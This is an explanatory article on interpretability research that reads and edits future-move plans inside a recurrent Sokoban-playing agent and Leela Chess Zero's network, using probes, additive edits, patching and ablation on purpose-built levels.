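# Editing the internal plans of game-playing neural networks: Sokoban agents and Leela Chess Zero

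## Background: two games, two networks and the tools for editing them

The internal activations of some neural networks that learn to play games contain information about moves the networks will make several turns later. Researchers can read this information with simple statistical tools. They have also edited it by changing a network's activations mid-game and checking whether its play changes to match. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a neural network does from the computations inside it. Here, a plan is a sequence of future actions that a network represents before taking them.

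Most of the experiments use either DRC, a recurrent agent that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, or the neural network inside Leela Chess Zero, a very strong chess engine. Researchers have written new plans into the Sokoban agent, while in Leela they have mostly overwritten or deleted information about future moves.

### Sokoban

Sokoban is played on a grid of squares. An agent moves up, down, left or right among walls and has to push every box onto a target square. When it walks into a box, the box moves one square in the same direction. If a wall or another box blocks the box, neither it nor the agent moves. The agent cannot pull boxes. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) describes a version with four boxes and four targets in an eight-by-eight area, where an episode ends after about 120 steps if the agent has not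 finished.

Sokoban is hard because the player can't pull boxes. A box pushed into a corner stays there. A box against a wall can only slide along that wall, and if no target lies on it the level is lost, even though the agent may keep walking for another hundred steps. A losing push can also look like progress, as when the first box goes onto the nearest target and blocks the only corridor to the others. A player that judges moves by their immediate result will fall into such traps, so solving difficult levels is at least some evidence of foresight. The general problem is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory.

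Nearly all the experiments use levels from Boxoban, a public collection from *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019). The collection has three grades. The "unfiltered" set contains 900,000 training levels straight from a random generator. The "medium" set contains only levels that a fairly weak agent failed to solve in ten attempts, and the "hard" set contains 3,332 levels that a stronger agent failed to solve in ten attempts. The grade matters when comparing experiments, because an agent can do well on many easy levels by pushing each box along an obvious route.

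### The DRC agent

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by reward. Some of these agents are model-based, meaning that before acting they search through a model of how the game responds to moves, which is either supplied by the programmers or learned. A model-free agent has no explicit model or search procedure, only a network that turns observations into moves. Guez and colleagues, then at DeepMind, suspected that such a network might still learn to plan if it had enough capacity and could repeat its computations enough times. They built an architecture called the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. DRC(3,3), the version used in most later work, has three recurrent layers and runs them three times for every step of the game.

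The board first passes through a small convolutional encoder. A convolutional layer applies the same block of weights, its kernel, at every square, so the new values at a square depend only on a small patch around it. The encoded board then enters a stack of three ConvLSTM layers. An LSTM is a recurrent network that carries two sets of numbers forward in time: a cell state c, which serves as memory, and an output h, which the rest of the network reads. At each update it computes

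c ← f ⊙ c + i ⊙ u

h ← o ⊙ tanh(c)

where u is newly computed content, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and f, i and o are gates, numbers that control how much old content stays, how much new content enters and how much of the result becomes visible outside. In a ConvLSTM the gates and the new content all come from convolutions, here with kernels three squares wide, and both c and h keep the shape of the board. Each has 32 channels, which means 32 numbers for every square. Together the three layers therefore hold 192 numbers per square, and these make up the hidden state.

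This board-shaped memory makes the agent unusually easy to edit. A researcher can change what the network represents about a square by changing only the numbers stored at that square. However, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* that channels in their agent are offset by up to a couple of squares from the part of the board they describe, so they had to measure the offset for each channel.

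One pass through all three layers is a tick. The weights do not change from tick to tick, and the encoded board goes into every layer each time. If F stands for one tick, s for the hidden state and e for the encoded board, a game step amounts to

s(t) = F(F(F(s(t−1), e(t)), e(t)), e(t)).

That gives nine layers of computation in sequence between an observation and a move. The top layer's output feeds into the bottom layer at the next tick. Each layer also receives a summary of its own previous output, pooled over the whole board, so information doesn't have to cross the board one square at a time. After the third tick, a small fully connected network takes the top layer's output as input. One part, the policy head, produces a probability for each possible move, and another estimates the reward still to come.

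During training the agent receives 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box it puts on a target. It loses 1 for pushing a box off a target and a small amount for every step. The agent isn't given solutions or trained to predict its own moves, so any plan in the hidden state is a by-product of learning to earn reward.

The later editing experiments use two separately trained copies of DRC(3,3). Bush and colleagues trained theirs for 250 million game steps on a symbolic encoding of the board, with seven possible contents for each square. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained theirs for about two billion steps on images with one pixel per square, and used it again in 2025. Their network has 1.29 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Results that both groups find are more convincing because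 the networks were trained separately, but differences in their success rates may come from the networks as well as the editing methods.

### The first evidence that the agent plans

Guez and colleagues took what they called a behaviourist approach to planning. They asked whether the agent had three abilities expected of a planner, rather than how the agent worked inside.

The first was to handle unfamiliar situations. After a billion steps of training, DRC(3,3) solved 99% of unfiltered levels that were not in its training set. A ResNet, a much larger network without recurrence, solved 96%, and I2A, an agent with components built specifically to simulate future states, solved 84%. DRC(3,3) trained on levels with four boxes, but its performance fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven.

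They also expected a planner to learn from limited data. When the team cut the training set to 10,000 levels, performance was 6.5% lower on new levels than on the training levels. For DRC(1,1), a smaller version with one layer and one tick, the gap was 33.5%.

The remaining test has had the most influence on later work. The team made the agent compute for up to ten steps at the start of a level before it could act. These thinking steps brought no new information, since the board did not change, yet the agents solved about 5% more of the medium levels. An LSTM without the board-shaped memory showed no such gain. Taufeeque and colleagues found almost the same effect in their own copy, an improvement of 4.7% with six thinking steps, and a partial explanation for it. On levels that the agent solved only with the extra time, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early when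 it did not get that time.

This evidence fits planning well but does not establish it. Bush and colleagues point out that another mechanism, such as a large collection of learned rules of thumb, might generate the same behaviour in these environments. Taufeeque and colleagues add that the original claim never specified what it would mean for the network to plan internally. Stronger evidence requires looking at the hidden state and eventually changing it.

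### Leela's policy network

Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many possible continuations and chooses a move based on the results. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the policy network alone, without the search. This network takes one position and returns a probability for every legal move in a single forward pass from input to output, so any look-ahead must happen within that pass.

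Leela's network is a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. Its tokens are the 64 squares of the chessboard instead of pieces of text. Each square has a vector of 768 numbers, called the residual stream, which every layer updates. Attention heads move information between squares. For each pair of squares, a head computes how strongly one square's vector should influence the other's. The network has 15 layers with 24 heads each, and its 109 million parameters are about 85 times as many as the Sokoban agent has.

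In its final step, the network scores each move using only the vectors at two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one it lands on. This suggested to Jenner and colleagues that the network might also store information about future moves on the squares of those moves, and their experiments start from that hypothesis.

Unlike DRC, the version of Leela that Jenner and colleagues studied learned by imitating the output of tree searches that an earlier model had carried out. Its training targets therefore already reflected lookahead, though only in the form of a good move for the current position. The original network also receives the preceding positions, which would have made it awkward to test artificial changes to the board, so they fine-tuned it to ignore the history and found that it played as well as before. The network plays strongly even without search. A bot using a slightly smaller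 Leela network this way has held ratings above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, well above most amateurs and somewhat below the best humans.

A plan in chess has to include the opponent's replies. Jenner and colleagues count each player's move separately, so the third move of a line is the first player's second move.

### Repeated computation and fixed depth

When a researcher changes some of the Sokoban agent's activations during one tick, the next tick applies the same kernels to the altered state, along with the true board, and this repeats through the remaining ticks and game steps. If the change is consistent enough with the rest of the computation, it may persist and spread to neighbouring squares, so a small edit can redirect the agent for the rest of the level. But the change may also disappear, because the network can recompute the old plan from the board and the unedited squares.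 Researchers sometimes repeat an edit at every step to prevent this.

An edit in Leela does not last as long. Each of the 15 layers has its own weights and runs once per position. A change made halfway up passes through the remaining layers to the output. Those layers can compensate for some of the damage, but their number is fixed. The network keeps nothing from one position to the next, so a single edit can alter at most one move. Guez and colleagues drew a similar contrast between DRC and ResNets, noting that a deep network without recurrence could in principle carry out an iterative procedure within one time step but cannot store the partial result for the next.

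### Four tools

A linear probe is a small classifier that reads a fact from a network's activations. To train one, a researcher runs the network on many levels, records its activations and labels each record with the fact in question, such as the direction in which a box will next leave a given square. The researcher can add this label only after the agent has played on. For each possible answer, the probe learns a weight vector and computes a score by multiplying the vector with the activations entry by entry and adding up the results. It gives the answer with the highest score. Probes need to be simple so that they can't work out the answer themselves. The smallest probes of Bush and colleagues take the 32 cell-state numbers at one square as input and choose among five answers, so they have 160 parameters, too few to solve a Sokoban level. The team also trained identical probes on the raw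 board. If those do much worse, the network has evidently computed something that a probe can't read as easily from the board.

An additive edit adds such a vector to the network's activations. The weight vector for "up" marks the direction in activation space along which the score for "up" rises fastest, so adding it at a square should make the network represent that square as one from which the box will go up. The edit is targeted in the sense that it leaves the components of the activations at right angles to the vector unchanged. Its strength is hard to choose, because a weak edit may leave the old plan in place, while a strong one can give the activations values that the network never produces in ordinary play and make the agent behave erratically. Constrained edits are meant to reduce this problem by making the smallest change that brings the probe's score to a chosen value.

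Activation patching replaces some of a network's activations with ones the same network produced on another input. It needs two inputs that differ in one detail, for instance a chess position and the same position without one of its pawns. The researcher runs the network on both, then runs it again on the original position, replacing the activations at one place, perhaps a single square in a single layer, with those from the altered position. If the output changes sharply, that place held information about the difference and the output depended on it. The choice of the second input matters because, when the two positions differ too much, most components have different activations and the researcher learns little about any particular mechanism.

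Ablation removes a component's contribution, usually by setting it to zero or to its average over many inputs. Taufeeque and colleagues used averages in their 2025 paper to find out which parts of the Sokoban agent's memory matter. When they replaced the cell state c with its mean at the first tick of every game step, performance fell by about 21%. Doing the same to the forget gate f lowered performance by less than 3%. When they replaced the output h or any of the other gates, the agent solved no levels. So in their copy of the network, information passes from one step to the next mainly through h. Ablation results need careful interpretation, since a network may fail because it has lost specific information or because the replacement value has disrupted later computations. An average is usually less disruptive than zero, but it can still be a value that never occurs when the network runs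 normally.

### From prediction to cause

A probe can accurately predict a future move even if the network doesn't use the information the probe reads. When a box is beside a target with nothing in the way, anyone who can see the board can guess the next push. A network's activations always contain a good deal of information about the board, and the probe may be predicting the push from that alone. Or the network may compute the future move as a side effect, in activations that no later layer uses. It is also possible that the network relies on a plan, but the probe reads partly from other activations that are correlated with it. Taufeeque and colleagues argued in 2025 that this last problem affected earlier Sokoban probes, which they said find "a predictive, not causal representation". High accuracy would not reveal the problem, but edits made with such a probe would work less well than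 they should.

The remedy is to change the activations so that the probe gives a different answer, and then see whether behaviour changes accordingly. Kenneth Li and colleagues had argued for this test in 2023, in a study of a network trained on the board game Othello. For plans, Taufeeque and colleagues made it part of a definition. Let z(t) be the state of the network at time t, s(k) a possible state of the game at some later time k, and m a simple model such as a logistic regression. The network has a causally represented plan if two conditions hold:

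1. Prediction: m(z(t), s(k)) agrees with a(k), the action the network takes at time k, accurately enough on average over future times.
2. Causality: modifying z(t) alters the plan in the way m indicates, so that m(z(t), s(k)) and a(k) still agree after the change.

The formula includes the future game state s(k) because the information in the hidden state may not specify when each action will happen. For example, a probe may yield an arrow for every square, showing which way a box will leave it. Predicting the action at time k from these arrows also requires knowing where the boxes and the agent are by then. The model m must be simple because a powerful enough one could work out a solution from the board on its own, so its predictions would not show that the network had a plan. The definition sets no threshold for either condition, so readers have to judge whether the measured rates of prediction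 and successful intervention are high enough.

A successful edit is good evidence that a plan influences the agent's actions, but it doesn't show how the network formed the plan or whether it ever considered an alternative. Taufeeque and colleagues use the word "search" only for a process that generates several plans, evaluates their predicted outcomes and selects the best. Bush and colleagues require some of this even for planning. The agent must form plans, evaluate them by their predicted consequences and act under their influence.

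The causal condition requires that when the plan read from the network changes, the network's move changes to match. If play gets worse when a researcher deletes information about a future move, that shows only that the network was using the information for something. An edit that writes in a different direction for a box tests the condition directly, because the researcher can say in advance what the network should do. Patching and ablation, as Jenner and colleagues applied them to Leela, mainly measure how far the network's preference for the correct move falls. They therefore test whether the stored information matters, not whether the network would follow a different plan put in its place.

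## Reading future moves from the hidden state

To edit a plan, researchers first have to find it, which requires a guess about what form it takes. Bush and colleagues guessed that the Sokoban agent would plan in terms of individual squares, because what happens on a square depends only on its neighbours and the agent's memory has the same shape as the board.

Each square has two labels. The box-direction is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square. The agent-direction is the side from which the agent will next step onto it. Either label is "never" if the event doesn't happen in the rest of the episode. The labels change during play. For example, once the agent has crossed a square, its agent-direction refers to the next crossing, or becomes "never" if there isn't one.

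### Probing one square at a time

The team trained a separate probe for each layer, using the cell state after the last of the three ticks. Each 1x1 probe reads a single square and has 160 parameters, while each 3x3 probe also reads the eight surrounding squares and has 1,440. They trained the probes on 3,000 episodes from unfiltered levels and tested them on 1,000 episodes from levels outside the training set.

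Plain accuracy would be misleading here. The agent never pushes a box off most squares, so a probe could score well by always answering "never". Bush and colleagues used the macro F1 score instead. For a single class such as "up", precision P is the share of the probe's "up" answers that are correct, and recall R is the share of the true "up" squares that the probe finds. The F1 score for that class is

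F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

which is high only when both P and R are high. Macro F1 is the plain average over the five classes, so "up" counts as much as "never".

The baseline probes have the same design but read the raw board. A 1x1 baseline has access only to what stands on the square now, such as a wall or a box. For box-direction it scores 0.96 on "never", 0.31 on "right" and zero on the other three directions, which averages to 0.25. Averaging the other class scores that Bush and colleagues published gives these macro F1 figures:

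| Probe input | Box-direction, 1x1 | Box-direction, 3x3 | Agent-direction, 1x1 | Agent-direction, 3x3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Layer 2 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Layer 3 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Raw board | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.23 | 0.46 |

All three layers contain far more readable information about future moves than the board does. Bush and colleagues concluded that the agent stores its plan square by square, at the matching positions in its memory. If the plan for a square were spread over neighbouring positions, the 3x3 probes should score much higher than the 1x1 probes, but they gain only 0.01 to 0.08, and windows five or seven squares wide add little more. The baseline's score, by contrast, roughly doubles with a 3x3 window, because nearby walls and boxes reveal a lot about which pushes are possible. The gains are somewhat larger in layers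 1 and 3, so neighbouring positions may hold some information there, but a single position holds most of it.

The team also tested other possible forms for the plan. Probes that predicted only whether the agent would visit a square, without the direction, did only slightly better, so the agent does seem to store directions. Attempts to predict the agent's action a fixed number of steps ahead went badly. Probes that read a whole layer, with 10,240 parameters each, did only a little better than the same probes on the raw board, so the agent apparently doesn't store when it will make each move.

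These arrows usually form connected paths from boxes to targets when drawn over the board, often within the first few steps of an episode. Some plans lack an arrow or contain a wrong one. The box routes have fewer mistakes than the agent's own paths, where most errors are in how it walks from one push to the next. Bush and colleagues infer that the agent mainly plans box routes and then adds its own movements where needed.

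### Fifty steps ahead on hard levels

Taufeeque and colleagues trained their 2024 probes on the hard levels. Each probe read the h and c values from all three layers, a total of 192 numbers at each square. The researchers left out the first five steps of every episode because the plan is still forming then.

Their agent-direction label is also different, recording the direction in which the agent will next leave a square, while Bush and colleagues recorded the direction from which it enters. The two labels differ wherever the path bends. Bush and colleagues also tried the leaving direction, but their 1x1 probes predicted it less accurately. They had expected this, because in Sokoban the agent pushes a box by moving onto the box's square.

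On hard levels, the box-direction probe had an F1 score of 86.4% and the agent-direction probe 72.3%. These scores aren't directly comparable with those in the table above, because the agents, levels and probe inputs differ, and because Taufeeque and colleagues pooled the classes into one F1 score instead of averaging over them. Still, both groups could read box routes more reliably than the agent's own path. A probe for which box the agent would push next scored 74.2%, and one for which target it would fill next scored 54.3%.

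The box-direction probe also predicted at least 90% of the agent's box moves fifty steps before the agent made them, even though the median solution to an unfiltered training level takes only 30 steps. The 90% figure does not account for predicted moves that never happened.

Probes can also read plans in networks with other designs. Taufeeque and colleagues' probe for box-direction had an F1 score of 72.3% on the smaller DRC(1,1), but it was worse at moves far in the future. For a ResNet, which has no memory between steps, a probe on all the layers together scored 84.5%, while a probe on the best single layer scored 63.9%. Bush and colleagues probed a deeper ResNet of 24 blocks and could read box-direction best at about layer 10 and agent-direction best at about layer 16, which fits their view that box routes come first.

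The same labels don't work in every game. Bush and colleagues also trained a DRC(3,3) on Mini PacMan, in which the agent eats food in a maze while ghosts chase it. They found little trace of agent-direction until they limited the label to the next 16 steps. Even then, the 3x3 probes read the direction much better than the 1x1 probes, so this agent may spread the information over neighbouring positions. The team suspects that neither label quite matches what the agent represents, because its paths often seem to lead to something specific, such as a power pill, rather than end after a fixed number of steps.

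### How plans grow with computation

If the agent builds its plan gradually, the decoded arrows should improve while it stands still. Bush and colleagues held it in place for five thinking steps at the start of 1,000 episodes and applied their probes after each of the 15 ticks. Macro F1 rose over these ticks in all three layers. Taufeeque and colleagues saw the same trend in their agent. They also measured plan length by adding up the lengths of the unbroken chains of arrows that start at boxes, and found that the chains grew longer with more thinking time.

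F1 measures how closely the decoded plan, shown by the arrows, matches what the agent later did, so it could rise even on a level that the agent fails. The higher solve rate mentioned earlier, a gain of 4.7% with six thinking steps, is the evidence that the plans also get better. The levels that the agent solved only with more thinking steps tended to have longer optimal solutions, as one would expect if longer plans take more ticks to build.

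Bush and colleagues tested this last idea with levels they designed around a corridor. One box and its target are at the far end, and another target is at the entrance with a box beside it. The agent has to push the nearby box out of the way, because the obvious first move of pushing it onto the entrance target blocks the corridor and loses the level. To solve at least half of the levels, the agent needed no thinking steps when the corridor was two squares long, two when it was ten, and three when it was fourteen.

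The decoded plans suggest why. In examples with the longest corridor, the arrows at first lead the agent into the losing push. Over the following ticks, a path extends backwards, square by square, from the box at the far end towards the entrance. When it reaches the entrance target, the arrows for the first push change and the agent moves the nearby box aside. In other levels, Bush and colleagues saw paths grow forwards from boxes as well as backwards from targets, with several paths growing during the same tick.

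Bush and colleagues also changed the board during play. When they added a wall across a planned route, the arrows formed a new route around it over the next few steps. When they removed a wall and opened a shorter route, the agent switched to it in some levels and kept the old plan in others. They conjecture that the agent treats some routes as complete and stops working on them. These are selected examples, so they show what the agent can do but not how often it does it.

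The agent's plans become readable at about the same stage of training as it starts to benefit from extra thinking time. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of their agent after every million training steps for the first 50 million and trained new probes on each copy. Copies with more readable plans generally gained more from five thinking steps on medium-difficulty levels. This correlation doesn't show that one caused the other, since many abilities improve early in training.

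### Pacing

Taufeeque and colleagues found that their agent sometimes walks in a cycle and returns to its starting position without touching a box, even though every step carries a small penalty. They call this pacing. They recorded 13,702 cycles on medium levels, and most began within the first five steps, when a bad push can still ruin the level. Their explanation is that training favoured agents that delayed until the plan was ready. The agent has no action for standing still, so it can gain time only by walking.

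The probes give some support to this explanation. On hard levels, the box-direction probe's F1 score averaged 51% at the start of a cycle, compared with 68% at matching time steps in other episodes. During a cycle, the score rose by 0.96 percentage points per step, compared with 0.60 outside cycles, and the plan grew by 2.03 squares per step, compared with 1.37. But a poor plan has more room to improve, so the faster progress could result from the low starting point.

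Direct tests are more convincing. When the team held the agent still for six steps at the start of a level, about 75% of the early cycles disappeared. In another test, they held the agent still just as it was about to begin a cycle, for as many steps as the cycle would have taken. In at least 60% of levels, it then followed its original path for 30 steps or more, which suggests that standing still had served the same purpose as the cycle.

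They also retrained the agent with an extra action for standing still. The penalty for moving was always 0.1 points, while the penalty for standing still varied between 0.05 and 0.1. The smaller the penalty for standing still, the more often the agent did it, but the total number of steps spent on cycles and standing still stayed roughly constant. Some cycles remained in all these tests, and Taufeeque and colleagues accept that a minority are probably accidental.

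The agent's hidden state doesn't seem to clearly encode whether the agent is pacing. A probe for this reached an F1 score of only 31%, compared with 12.8% for always predicting pacing. Pacing may therefore be a habit that an unfinished plan triggers, without any separate decision to wait.

### The third move and beyond in Leela

In Leela, later moves must become readable within a single forward pass. Jenner and colleagues looked for the third move. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move, and kept those that were hard but that Leela could solve. A much smaller version of Leela had to give each of the player's moves a probability of at most 10%, while the full network had to give each at least 50%. To keep only puzzles where the opponent's reply was nearly forced, they also required the small network to give that reply at least 50%. This left 22,500 puzzles.

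Their probe predicts the square where the 3rd move will land by comparing the vector at the square where the 1st move lands with the vectors at all the other squares. The team trained it on 70% of the puzzles and tested it on the rest. Its accuracy mostly rose through the network and peaked at 92% after layer 12. Probes with the same design, trained on a randomly initialised copy of Leela, reached only 15%. A random network still passes on information about the board, so this comparison shows that the probe could not have found most of the answers by itself.

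The 92% applies to puzzles that Jenner and colleagues selected because Leela already prefers the right move at each of the player's turns and the opponent has one obvious reply. Without that selection, even a network that looked ahead perfectly might not have a single 3rd move to represent. In 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% before filtering, the reply lands on the same square as the 1st move, often because the player has sacrificed a piece there. Jenner and colleagues report generally weaker results when the two squares differ.

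Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, probed the same version of Leela for the 5th and 7th moves. The longest puzzles, about 2,200 of them, had seven-move solutions. In one group of these, the opponent's first reply lands on the square of the 1st move and every later move lands on a new square. Probe accuracy in this group was lower for moves further ahead. For the 7th move it was "considerably low, but still non-negligible" compared with a probe on a random network. The 7th move is only the player's fourth, a much shorter horizon than the fifty steps in Sokoban. But a step in Sokoban is often just part of a long walk or push, while every move in these puzzles is a separate tactical decision.

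### What decoding cannot show

These probes can't show whether a network compares several plans before choosing one. The Sokoban probes give only one answer for each square. If the agent held two routes for the same box and slightly favoured one, the map of the probes' answers would show only the favoured route's arrows wherever the two overlapped. Bush and colleagues saw the arrows shift away from blocked routes and took this as a sign that the agent evaluates its plans. Taufeeque and colleagues also saw plans change, but found no sign that the agent holds several plans at once or has a mechanism for choosing between them.

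They looked for such a mechanism by training probes to read the agent's estimate of future reward. Probes that read a whole layer explained at least 97.7% of the variation in this estimate, but these probes were probably just picking up the number of squares the agent still had to cross, which almost determines the reward. Probes at individual squares explained between 41% and 79%, and the team found no pattern in them that matched the values of different plans. They concluded, with low confidence, that the agent doesn't search in their strict sense of the word. Gradual repair of a single plan could produce most of the same decoded maps as search.

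Look-ahead is just as hard to distinguish from very good pattern recognition. A network trained on enough sacrifices might recognise the follow-up square directly, without working through the moves in between, and a probe would detect the same square either way. Cruz acknowledges that the chess experiments can't rule this out.

You also can't tell from a probe's accuracy which of the readable moves affect the network's choice. Cruz's probes could also find where the opponent's replies would land. But when Cruz replaced the activations on those squares with activations from an altered position, Leela's preference for the correct move hardly changed unless one of the player's own moves also landed there. Leela may use the replies indirectly, or store the information it needs about them elsewhere. A researcher who chose squares to edit by probe accuracy alone could easily pick some where an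 edit has almost no effect.

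## Adding probe vectors on purpose-built Sokoban levels

Researchers can use a probe to change a plan as well as to read it. A 1x1 probe's weight vector for each answer is as long as the cell state at a square, so they can simply add one to the other. Bush and colleagues replaced the cell state g at a square with

g′ = g + αw

where w is the probe's vector for the answer they wanted, such as "up", and α sets the strength of the edit. In their main experiments α was 1, so they added the vector exactly as the probe had learned it. They edited one layer of the network at a time.

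If the agent uses the plan that the probes decode, an edit like this should change where it goes many steps later, and researchers should be able to predict the new route. This is hard to test on ordinary levels. Some have only one workable solution, so an edit that changes the plan also makes the agent fail. Others have so many that researchers can't predict which one the agent should switch to. Bush and colleagues therefore built levels with two solutions, a short one that the agent normally chooses and a long one that it should choose after the edit.

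### Agent-Shortcut and Box-Shortcut levels

In an Agent-Shortcut level, all the boxes and targets are in one part of the board, and the agent can walk there by a short route or a long one. In a Box-Shortcut level, three boxes stand next to targets, and the agent can push the fourth to a target by a short route or a long one. The trained agent always makes the move it rates highest. Without an edit, it plays a given level the same way every time, so any change of route must come from the edit.

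The team designed 25 levels of each type by hand and made eight versions of each by rotating and reflecting it, which gave 200 levels per type but only 25 distinct layouts. Across the eight versions, the long route starts in each of the four directions equally often, so an edit can't score well just because the agent prefers moving in one direction, such as right.

The edit on an Agent-Shortcut level has two parts. At every step of the episode, the researchers add the agent-direction vector for "never" at the squares of the short path, which should make the agent represent them as squares it will not enter again. At the first square of the long path, they add the vector for the direction the agent would move to enter it ("down" in one published example). They add this second vector at every step only until the agent enters the square, because it represents the agent's next entry and would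 then be out of date.

On a Box-Shortcut level, the team uses box-direction vectors instead. They add the "never" vectors to the squares of the short route, again at every step. They add the direction vector to the box's starting square, because box-direction represents how a box leaves a square. They stop adding this vector once the agent has pushed the box away. In the published example, it is "right", the direction of the first push along the long route.

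The researchers mark only the start of the long route, and the agent has to work out the remaining steps or pushes by itself. They count an edit as successful only if the agent takes the long route and finishes the level.

### Success by layer

For comparison, the team repeated the experiment with vectors from probes with random weights, scaled to about the same length as the trained probes' vectors. The table gives the percentage of successful edits, with the mean and standard deviation over five probes of each kind.

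| Edited layer | Agent edits, trained | Agent edits, random | Box edits, trained | Box edits, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 94.6 ± 0.5 | 33.7 ± 32.7 | 56.2 ± 1.4 | 31.5 ± 13.9 |
| Layer 2 | 90.1 ± 1.9 | 29.8 ± 36.8 | 72.7 ± 1.1 | 30.9 ± 25.8 |
| Layer 3 | 98.8 ± 0.0 | 27.8 ± 37.9 | 80.6 ± 2.4 | 4.1 ± 5.4 |

With trained vectors, the agent edits succeeded at least 90% of the time in every layer. Box edits succeeded less often, especially in layer 1. This may be because pushing a box along a different route also requires the agent to walk to different squares to push from, and the edit contains nothing about that walking. Unlike a wrong step, which usually only wastes time, a wrong push can make the level unsolvable.

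Random vectors worked surprisingly often, in about 30% of cases for most of the comparisons. When a level has only two routes, anything that disturbs the agent's representation of the short one may be enough to send it along the other. Success rates also varied greatly between random probes, with large standard deviations. For agent edits in layer 3, the five success rates had a mean of 27.8% and a standard deviation of 37.9, so at least one set of random vectors must have redirected the agent roughly 70% of the time or more.

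This makes the high success rates on Agent-Shortcut levels less impressive, but it doesn't fully explain them. All five trained probes gave nearly the same result, which would be very unlikely by chance. The most convincing comparison is for box edits in layer 3, where trained vectors succeeded 80.6% of the time and random ones 4.1%. In layer 1 the rates were 56.2% and 31.5%, so much of the success there may come from disturbing the network in general. A vector for the wrong direction would be a stricter comparison than a random one, because it would be just as meaningful within the network but should lead to a different route.

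The success of an edit also doesn't closely follow probe accuracy. The 1x1 probes for box direction were most accurate in layer 2, but box edits worked best in layer 3, perhaps because that layer's output goes directly to the policy head.

### The plan after the edit

An edit could change the agent's route without changing its plan. The added vector might just make a particular move more likely, and the agent would then continue along the long route because it was already on it. To check whether the plan had changed, Bush and colleagues applied a 1x1 probe to layer 3 after four steps, in the same level with and without the edit. In their examples, the probe's arrows follow the short route without the edit and the long route with it.

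The probe's readings at the edited squares are unsurprising, because the researchers added the probe's own vectors there. But they added a direction at only one square of the long route, so the arrows on its other squares must come from the network's own computation. The network seems to have completed the plan from the part the researchers supplied.

The paper says only that these examples "suggest" that the agent behaves differently because it has formed a different plan. In a blog post, *Interpreting planning in model-free RL*, the first author treats the new plan as the reason for the new behaviour. The paper's caution seems right, because after four steps the agent may already be on the long route, and from there even an unedited agent might plan to continue. The team also gave no count of how often the decoded plan changed. Decoded plans for all 200 levels, taken just after the edit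 and before the first move, would be stronger evidence.

### Strength and number of edited squares

The strength that an edit needs depends on what the network already represents at the square. In symbols, the probe's score for answer j is w_j · g. Adding αw_k raises the score for answer k by α(w_k · w_k) and changes the score for answer j by α(w_j · w_k). The probe therefore switches from j to k when

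α(w_k · w_k − w_j · w_k) > w_j · g − w_k · g.

The right-hand side is the lead that j had before the edit. If "never" leads "up" by 6 points at some square, and one copy of the "up" vector closes the gap by 4, then α has to be greater than 1.5. At a square where "never" leads by only 2 points, anything above 0.5 is enough. With the same α everywhere, the edit will be too weak at some squares and needlessly strong at others. The formula also describes only the probe's output, and the rest of the network may respond more or less strongly.

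Bush and colleagues tried a range of values for α and found that edits worked best at intermediate values. They also varied how many squares of the long route received a direction vector, from zero to three. With a low α, adding vectors to more squares raised the success rate, presumably because several weak edits together were enough to establish the new route. With a high α, extra vectors lowered the success rate because each one pushed the activations further from their normal range.

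In another variation, the team left out the "never" vectors and added only the direction vectors. Success fell on both types of level, but much more on Agent-Shortcut levels. Bush and colleagues suggest that the agent plans its own path largely by avoiding squares marked "never", and relies less on such marks when it plans box routes.

There is a simpler explanation: the difference between the two types of level may come from what the labels mean on the squares where the researchers put the vectors. On a Box-Shortcut level, both routes begin at the box's square, and the box can leave that square in only one direction, so a vector for the long route contradicts the first arrow of the short route. On an Agent-Shortcut level, the direction vector goes on a square outside the short path. It means that the agent will enter this square at some point, which is compatible with taking the short path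 first. Without the "never" vectors, the edit doesn't rule out the agent's original path. Both kinds of planning could therefore work in the same way.

A successful edit therefore requires a good probe, the right choice of squares, strength and timing, and a level in which a changed plan would be visible. AI systems that attempted the same research had more trouble with editing than with probing. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a group of six AI agents a trained Sokoban agent and asked them whether the Sokoban agent forms internal plans and how these plans guide its behaviour. Chung also co-wrote the original study. The AI agents had no internet access and could not see the original results, which the researchers had divided into 11 findings.

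Over three runs, the AI agents recovered an average of 8.33 of the 11 findings, or 75.8%. They did better on findings about probing than on findings about plan formation or causal edits. When Du and Chung removed two mechanisms that encouraged the agents to stay with one line of research, recovery fell to 57.9%, with a large drop in the findings about edits. The underlying language models may have seen the original paper in training, but memory alone can't explain the agents' results, because other research systems running the same models recovered at most 19.2% of the findings.

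### Cutoff levels

The Shortcut edits make the agent play worse because the long route wastes steps. Almost any interference with a network can make it play worse, so Bush and colleagues also built levels where a successful edit should make the agent play better.

The team calls these Cutoff levels. They closely resemble the corridor levels it used to test thinking steps, where pushing the nearby box onto the entrance target blocks the way to the box at the far end. The agent starts one square away from the nearby box.

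There are 200 Cutoff levels, again made from 25 designs. The agent solves none of them without thinking steps, but solves the vast majority when given enough. The network can therefore find the solution, but it normally makes the losing push first. The team wanted to see whether an edit could supply what the extra computation would have produced.

The team tried three edits. The "agent-only" edit adds an agent-direction vector on the target at the corridor entrance, for the step into the corridor. During thinking steps, this direction appears at the entrance once the planned path has grown back to it from the far end. The "box-only" edit adds a box-direction vector on the nearby box's square, for pushing that box out of the way. The "agent-and-box" edit combines the two. The team repeated each edit at every tick until the agent had moved the nearby box, then let the agent finish the level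 on its own.

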